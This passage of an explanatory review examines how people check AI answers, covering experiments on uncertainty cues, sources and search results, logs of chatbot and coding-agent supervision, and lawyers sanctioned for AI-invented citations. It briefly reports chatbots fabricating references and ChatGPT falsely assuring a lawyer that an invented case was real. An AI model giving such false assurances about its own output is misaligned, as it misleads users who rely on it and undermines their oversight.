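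Shading individual words to show the AI's uncertainty raised agreement with its answers from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose from 52% to 57% when the answer was wrong and from 83% to 89% when it was right. People thus relied more on the AI without becoming better at telling when it was wrong.

A much larger experiment found that people may both trust an answer less and examine it less when they see signs of uncertainty. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results on public issues to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. For some participants, colored highlighting marked passages the AI was uncertain about, or both uncertain and confident passages. Both versions lowered trust, and people who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results than people who saw the same text without it.

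A survey that measured only trust might have counted this as greater caution. Some participants may have dismissed the answer as not worth more effort, as the parent might ignore a doubtful dose instead of calling the pharmacist. Dismissing doubtful answers reduces the risk of being misled, but it also means rejecting some correct ones.

Links to sources had the opposite effect in the same experiment. People trusted the results more, clicked more and spent longer on them. Trust rose about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Opening a dead link should make a reader suspicious, so many participants probably took the presence of links as a sign of quality without testing them. Li and Aral also displayed a randomly chosen percentage of other users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. People trusted the results less when the percentage was low, so perceived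 risk can evidently change in response to a signal that carries no information about accuracy.

Other research is more favorable to sources. Blanchard and colleagues consider an experiment by Kim and colleagues the clearest evidence on the subject. In it, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that Kim and colleagues had made sure the sources contained correct information, and that participants clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. This may explain much of the disagreement, since good sources help the minority who open them, but people who don't open them can be just as reassured by bad ones.

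### Evidence that is already on the screen

If people rarely open links, an interface can show them the evidence instead. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Participants could click to view two documents relevant to the claim in the same window. For each claim, they chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

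All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. That is far more checking than in the studies with outside links, as one would expect if people check more when checking takes less effort. The comparison is rough, because fact-checking was the whole purpose of this task.

An explanation from the AI replaced some of this checking too. Of the participants who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also read an explanation. This did no detectable harm, since participants with and without explanations used the AI's wrong verdicts about equally often, in roughly a third of cases. The explanations may have summarized the evidence well enough, and some participants said they helped them spot mistakes in the AI's logic.

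Participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty score was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower. This was more influence than the score warranted, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was as common with wrong verdicts as with right ones. Participants had no way of knowing this, and certainty scores may well be informative outside the experiment. Still, the result suggests that people accept an AI's estimate of its own reliability without finding out whether it is accurate.

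Nahar and colleagues tested search results as a form of evidence. They asked 560 Americans to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers to everyday questions. Three answers were correct, three contained a small hallucination and three a large one. To the question of what happens if you swallow gum, for example, the small hallucination was that gum often blocks the intestines. The large one was that it wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results, and others had to run a search themselves. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), the average ratings were:

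| | Correct answer | Small hallucination | Large hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results of either kind made people believe hallucinations less. Only people who searched for themselves also believed correct answers more, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just warier. They rated correct answers 0.74 points higher than small hallucinations, compared with 0.32 points among people without search results. The quality of the results does not explain the advantage of searching for oneself, because about 91% of the results in both groups with search results contained at least one correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI presents evidence that confirms its own answer.

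The remaining errors are more worrying, because participants still rated small hallucinations at about 3.4, on the believing side of the scale, even though the truth was almost always on the screen. So the *q* in the checking rule can be well below 1 even when the evidence is easy to find. The experiment also did not show who would search voluntarily, because the researchers required one group to search and gave the other no choice about seeing the results.

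### Seeing the AI make a mistake

People also learn about errors from using an AI. In experiments they reported in 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The psychologists named this reaction "algorithm aversion". It is reasonable to lose trust in an algorithm after an error that reveals how accurate it is, but not to turn to a less accurate human instead, so algorithm aversion is a form of underreliance.

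Later experiments show that an error has this effect only if people can see it. Drivers in the simulator trusted the car less after it swerved toward the lane marking, which is an obvious failure. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot's bad record had this effect only when participants received feedback, perhaps because a chatbot's wrong answer may look exactly like a right one.

In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right about three of them. Some got a wrong answer to their first question and others got a right one. Over the whole task, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the chatbot or looked for information elsewhere. The researchers gave participants no feedback, so those who got a wrong answer first may never have noticed the mistake.

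Search results can supply some of the missing feedback. Everyone in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues read six hallucinations, but people who saw search results gave the AI an overall rating of about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 among those who did not. A company that makes checking easier may therefore make its product look worse without making it less accurate.

Remembering earlier errors can also make people check answers. Several participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues said they had verified answers because a chatbot had misinformed them before, and others became suspicious when a link did not work. Someone who uses a fairly reliable chatbot may have no earlier errors to remember.

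### Habitual users and habitual checkers

Repeated use may also affect how carefully people read. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, with 338 American business students in a first experiment and 563 online workers in a second. Participants saw a hospital's discharge instructions for a patient next to a version by GPT-4o. For a random half, the AI version contained errors in critical medical details, three in the first experiment and six in the second. Participants then rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale. They had also reported their learned dependency, meaning how habitually they rely on AI to make decisions and find information.

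On average, people trusted the accurate version more, but this difference was smaller among more dependent people. In the second experiment, people of average dependency trusted the accurate version 0.20 points more. Each extra point on the five-point dependency scale was associated with 0.82 points more trust after reading the inaccurate version but only 0.36 points more after reading the accurate one, so the estimated difference disappears at about 0.44 points above average dependency.

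This is consistent with the idea that habit makes people check less carefully, but there are other explanations. The researchers randomized the accuracy of the text but not people's dependency. Someone who tends to agree with every statement in a questionnaire would report both high dependency and high trust, whatever the text contained. Two of the four trust questions in the second experiment were about AI tools in general, and errors in one set of instructions might not change people's answers to those questions. In the first experiment, the questions about trust and dependency overlapped so much that they may not have measured separate things.

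For some participants, Ahmed and colleagues also bolded key passages, including those with errors. This had no significant effect on trust, either overall or among dependent users. The bolding drew attention to the passages without suggesting that they might be wrong. Participants had both texts in front of them and could have found the errors by comparing the two. The experiments measured whether participants noticed the errors, but did not record whether they compared the texts.

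*The Decision to Verify* recorded checking with a browser extension that logged the pages people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted at least one website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 did so for none of them. Nearly three quarters of participants either always checked in this way or never did, so checking looks more like a personal habit than a response to each answer.

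Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, but people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to do so. For someone with a 50% chance of visiting an ordinary website for a given question, the study's estimates imply that one standard deviation more trust would lower that chance to about 6%, while thinking the question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot would raise it to about 60%. People therefore did check particular answers more when they thought an error was more likely, but their general trust in chatbots mattered much more.

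The study measured this trust after the experiment but treats it as something people had beforehand. Some participants may have reported less trust because they found websites that contradicted the chatbot, so part of the relationship could come from checking lowering trust. People who agree to install a tracking extension may also differ from other users, and may check more because they know researchers can see what they do.

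Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict, such as whether dolphins or elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognize themselves in a mirror, so a participant could check conscientiously and still find a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, though they may also have differed in other ways.

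Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The chatbot was right half the time, so these effects largely canceled out and trust had no clear relationship with overall accuracy. A warning that only lowered everyone's trust would probably have helped some participants avoid wrong answers but led others to reject right ones. Knowledge of AI was more useful, as participants who were more familiar with chatbot-related terms and ideas were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, even though they did not check more often.

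### Doubt that leaves no trace in the answer

Most experiments on warnings and cues record only people's final decisions. All 18 studies listed in the review by Blanchard and colleagues examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When reliance changes, researchers usually have to assume that people doubted or checked more, and when it does not, they cannot tell why. For example, the medical students in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues may have overlooked the notice, doubted the chatbot but not checked its advice, or checked the advice and missed the errors. A more prominent notice would help only in the first case.

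Checking can also change while reliance stays the same. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people agreed with the AI about 67% of the time both with scores for each reasoning step and without any uncertainty information. But people who saw the scores clicked on links for far fewer questions, an effect that a study measuring only agreement would have missed.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues logged how 77 people solved quizzes, summarized articles and planned trips with a chatbot that gave them some plausible misinformation. People who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task. Some hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it, and their final answers alone would not show that hesitation.

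The review also found no study that compared how much people scrutinize answers about different subjects while keeping everything else the same. Many experiments use medical questions because errors there seem serious, but they don't include a less serious subject for comparison, so they can't show whether the parent would be more skeptical of a dose of ibuprofen than of a recipe.

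## What people do in real use

Participants in experiments know that researchers are studying them, and they usually lose little by accepting a wrong answer. Records of ordinary use show what people do out of habit, in a hurry, and with their own work, health or money at stake. But these records almost never include how risky people thought an answer was. If someone doesn't check an answer, we can't tell from a log whether they saw no danger, saw it but found checking too much trouble, or sensibly judged that an error would not matter.

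### Clicks on cited sources

Google puts an AI summary, with links to its sources, above the results of some searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* examines how often people follow those links, using the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced a summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

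People had sources to check, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three. Participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues opened links far more often, but they were answering difficult medical questions for a study. Many people on Google only want to know something like an actor's age. If an error would do them almost no harm, then under the checking rule they shouldn't check, however unreliable the summary is.

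The 1% figure is also a poor measure of checking, because people might open a source just to read more about the subject, or check a summary by clicking an ordinary search result instead.

The figures also don't show how much the summaries themselves reduced clicking. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of searches with one or two. Pages with and without summaries therefore answered different kinds of search, which may explain some of the difference between the 8% and 15% click rates.

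### Questions put to a chatbot

Chat logs show whether people question an answer within the conversation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each one. The data came from a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases.

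This is much more questioning than Pew's figure might suggest, but much of it may be weak verification, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the system that may have made the mistake. Users often had little else to check against. About 32% of the answers referred to research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% of the recorded answers contained a web address.

The 28.7% could also overstate or understate how often people scrutinize answers in general. It excludes answers that received no reply, and so leaves out people who read an answer and left, whether or not they checked it elsewhere. A language model classified the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

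Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, in the tenth with the most scrutiny, users checked or challenged answers in at least 71% of exchanges. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, and 5.2% of those about writing. People may question answers more when factual errors matter more, but technical errors are also easier to notice because the code fails to run.

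Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Most of this association disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. Users questioned more answers in some conversations than in others, perhaps out of habit, as in the experiment where most people either always visited other websites or never did. The chatbot may also have made more mistakes in the conversations where users questioned more.

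Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses a narrower definition and finds much less checking. The company, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined 9,830 conversations with several exchanges from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%. They checked facts less often when Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code (5.5%, against 9.2% in other conversations).

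A finished-looking product may discourage questions, but Anthropic also suggests that people may run an app to test it, or show a draft to a colleague, without telling Claude. Some products, such as a page design, contain few facts to check.

Whether 8.7% is low depends on how many conversations contain anything worth checking. *WildClaims* (2025) examined 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that between 18% and 76% contained factual claims that needed verification, depending on the method. Many of these claims appeared in conversations about tasks such as creative writing or editing. If the same were true of Claude, and all the fact-checking took place where it was needed, users would have checked facts in between 11% and 48% of the conversations that called for it. That range is too wide to show whether people check far too little.

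### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents write code and run commands for a user, so a mistake can delete files or expose passwords before anyone has looked at the code. Many agents therefore ask permission before they act. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 47.7% of the software practitioners it surveyed believed they read these requests carefully. It also cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests.

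Users who approve 93% of requests may still be reviewing them carefully. If 95% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of them. To judge the users, we would need to know whether they refused the dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% among new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift their oversight from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

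That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect substitute for approvals. Users interrupted for many reasons, 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

People seem to supervise agents less closely on complex tasks, where errors may be harder to notice. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks are not necessarily riskier, though, and approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

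In the same data, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, and few groups of similar actions scored high on both risk and independence from human direction. This is somewhat reassuring, but most actions carried little risk, so we would expect few such groups even if people ignored risk when deciding how closely to supervise. Claude also sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures are upper limits.

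*SWE-chat*, an independent study by Stanford University researchers (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after another 46%, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. These objections may reflect taste as much as concern about risk.

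Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with the agent asking in only about 3% of turns. The users and periods differed, so the results could both be right, but the second, which is independent of Anthropic, is a reason not to assume that an agent will ask when it should.

In 41% of the Stanford sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers saved to their projects, a practice known as vibe coding. A scanning program found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in these sessions, nearly four times the rate in sessions where humans wrote all the code. Yet users objected about as often as in other sessions, and they kept 65% of the agent's code, compared with 56% in sessions where they wrote part of the code themselves.

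So these users faced a higher measured risk without visibly supervising the agent more. They may not have perceived the risk, since a program with a security flaw usually runs just as well as one without. Nobody asked the developers what they thought, so this can't be confirmed from the logs.

Surveys can ask people how they check AI outputs, but they don't record behavior. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. They reported being somewhat more careful with sensitive actions. 21% said they often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools.

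When developers are compared with one another, however, those with more reason to be careful were generally less so. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

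The odds of careless approval were 2.8 times as high among people who knew of a problem, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They adjusted for use because frequent users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests out of habit. Careless approval could also explain the link, since developers who approve requests carelessly may run into more problems. People who know of an incident also may not believe that their own agent is about to cause one.

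Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. A person can check one kind of output and neglect another, and a single question about "checking AI" would miss this difference.

### Sixteen researchers thinking aloud

To find out why people check AI outputs, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026, *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*) watched 16 academic researchers use language models of their choice, mostly ChatGPT. Each participant spent half an hour on a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarizing a paper, while sharing their screen and thinking aloud. Participants learned that the study was about verification only in the interview that followed.

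Participants often checked an answer when it conflicted with something they knew. Bold claims without references also made them suspicious, as did wording that didn't sound like the paper the model was summarizing. Some were wary because they remembered "phantom references" from earlier sessions. These triggers work best for people who already know the subject. Newcomers often accepted what they read, although some were more cautious because they knew they lacked expertise.

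Whether participants checked also depended on how important the information was. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had named the wrong version of a model but let it pass because the difference did not affect the task. The same person checked where a paper's data came from because that was the point of the exercise. Six participants in all openly accepted inaccuracies without checking further. This may have been a reasonable use of time, although a researcher who counted accepted errors would call it overreliance.

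Six participants put off checking until they were ready to use the information in their research. This saves them from checking material they will never use. But they may forget which claims they have not checked, and a false claim may influence their thinking in the meantime, as in the robbery experiment by Pantazi and colleagues.

Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust language models, yet they used them because they were useful. Trust also changed within a session. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, checked a quotation against the paper. It combined parts of two separate sentences, and the participant accepted it as correct. The participant then left the next two quotations unchecked, although one good quotation is little evidence that the others are accurate.

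Participants checked outputs by opening the cited source, searching Google Scholar, asking the model for better sources or consulting another model. Asking the same model again sometimes failed badly. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in proper academic format. Checking outside the chatbot worked better but took effort. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after dropping "theory".

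Checks also led people to reject things wrongly. One participant discarded a paper because a research tool had mislabelled it as a systematic review (a survey of existing studies), even though the chatbot had described it as a study.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues had no list of the errors in the answers, so they couldn't calculate what share of the errors people caught. Thinking aloud also mainly reveals deliberate decisions. Participants who accepted a sentence without thinking had nothing to say about it, so the study probably understates how often people skip checks without deliberating.

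### Invented citations in court

Some lawyers have filed documents that cite cases invented by chatbots, though lawyers should be among the most careful users of AI. They know how to look up a case, their opponents have every reason to expose a false one, and judges can punish them. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have treated these filings as a professional failure to check the citations rather than an excusable fault in the tool.

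The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited nonexistent decisions and stood by them when the court asked questions. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, said he had believed ChatGPT could not make up cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes.

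In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined the lawyer Amir Mostafavi $10,000 in September 2025 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. Mostafavi said he had written the drafts himself, improved them with ChatGPT and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He had not known that such tools often invent legal sources, and he did not read the final text before filing it.

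Both men had a reason to say they had not known, since knowingly filing a false citation would have been worse. If they were telling the truth, a larger fine might not have helped, because people who don't expect an invented case see no reason to look for one. Both also describe using AI to check the AI output. Looking up each case in a legal database would have been far more likely to reveal the problem.

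Lawyers have to verify what a chatbot produces, but the law doesn't demand the same care of everyone. Blanchard and colleagues also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the customer could have checked it against the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material in filings. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025, when Charlotin was adding several a day. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves rather than lawyers.

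It also can't show how often lawyers check. Let *N* be the number of AI-assisted filings, *h* the share of drafts that contain an invented citation, *v* the share of drafts that someone checks, *q* the chance that a check catches the problem, and *d* the chance that a court notices a remaining one and it reaches the database. The number of recorded cases is then

$$F = N \times h \times (1 - vq) \times d$$

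Suppose that 5% of drafts contain an invented citation, a check catches it 95% of the time, and half of the filings that slip through end up in the database. Two very different professions would then produce almost the same count:

| | Few drafts checked | Most drafts checked |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of drafts checked | 30% | 90% |
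| Filed with an invented citation | 715 | 725 |
| Recorded cases | About 358 | About 363 |

For the same reason, the count is weak evidence about deterrence. If the first column described one year and the second column described the next, checking would have tripled without reducing the number of cases. The count could also rise because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented citations, which increases *d*. It could fall because newer models invent fewer citations, even if lawyers became less careful.

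Researchers could learn more by randomly sampling court filings from before and after a well-known sanction. They would look up every citation and ask the lawyers, in confidence, whether they had used AI, how likely they had thought it was to invent a case, and what they had done to check.
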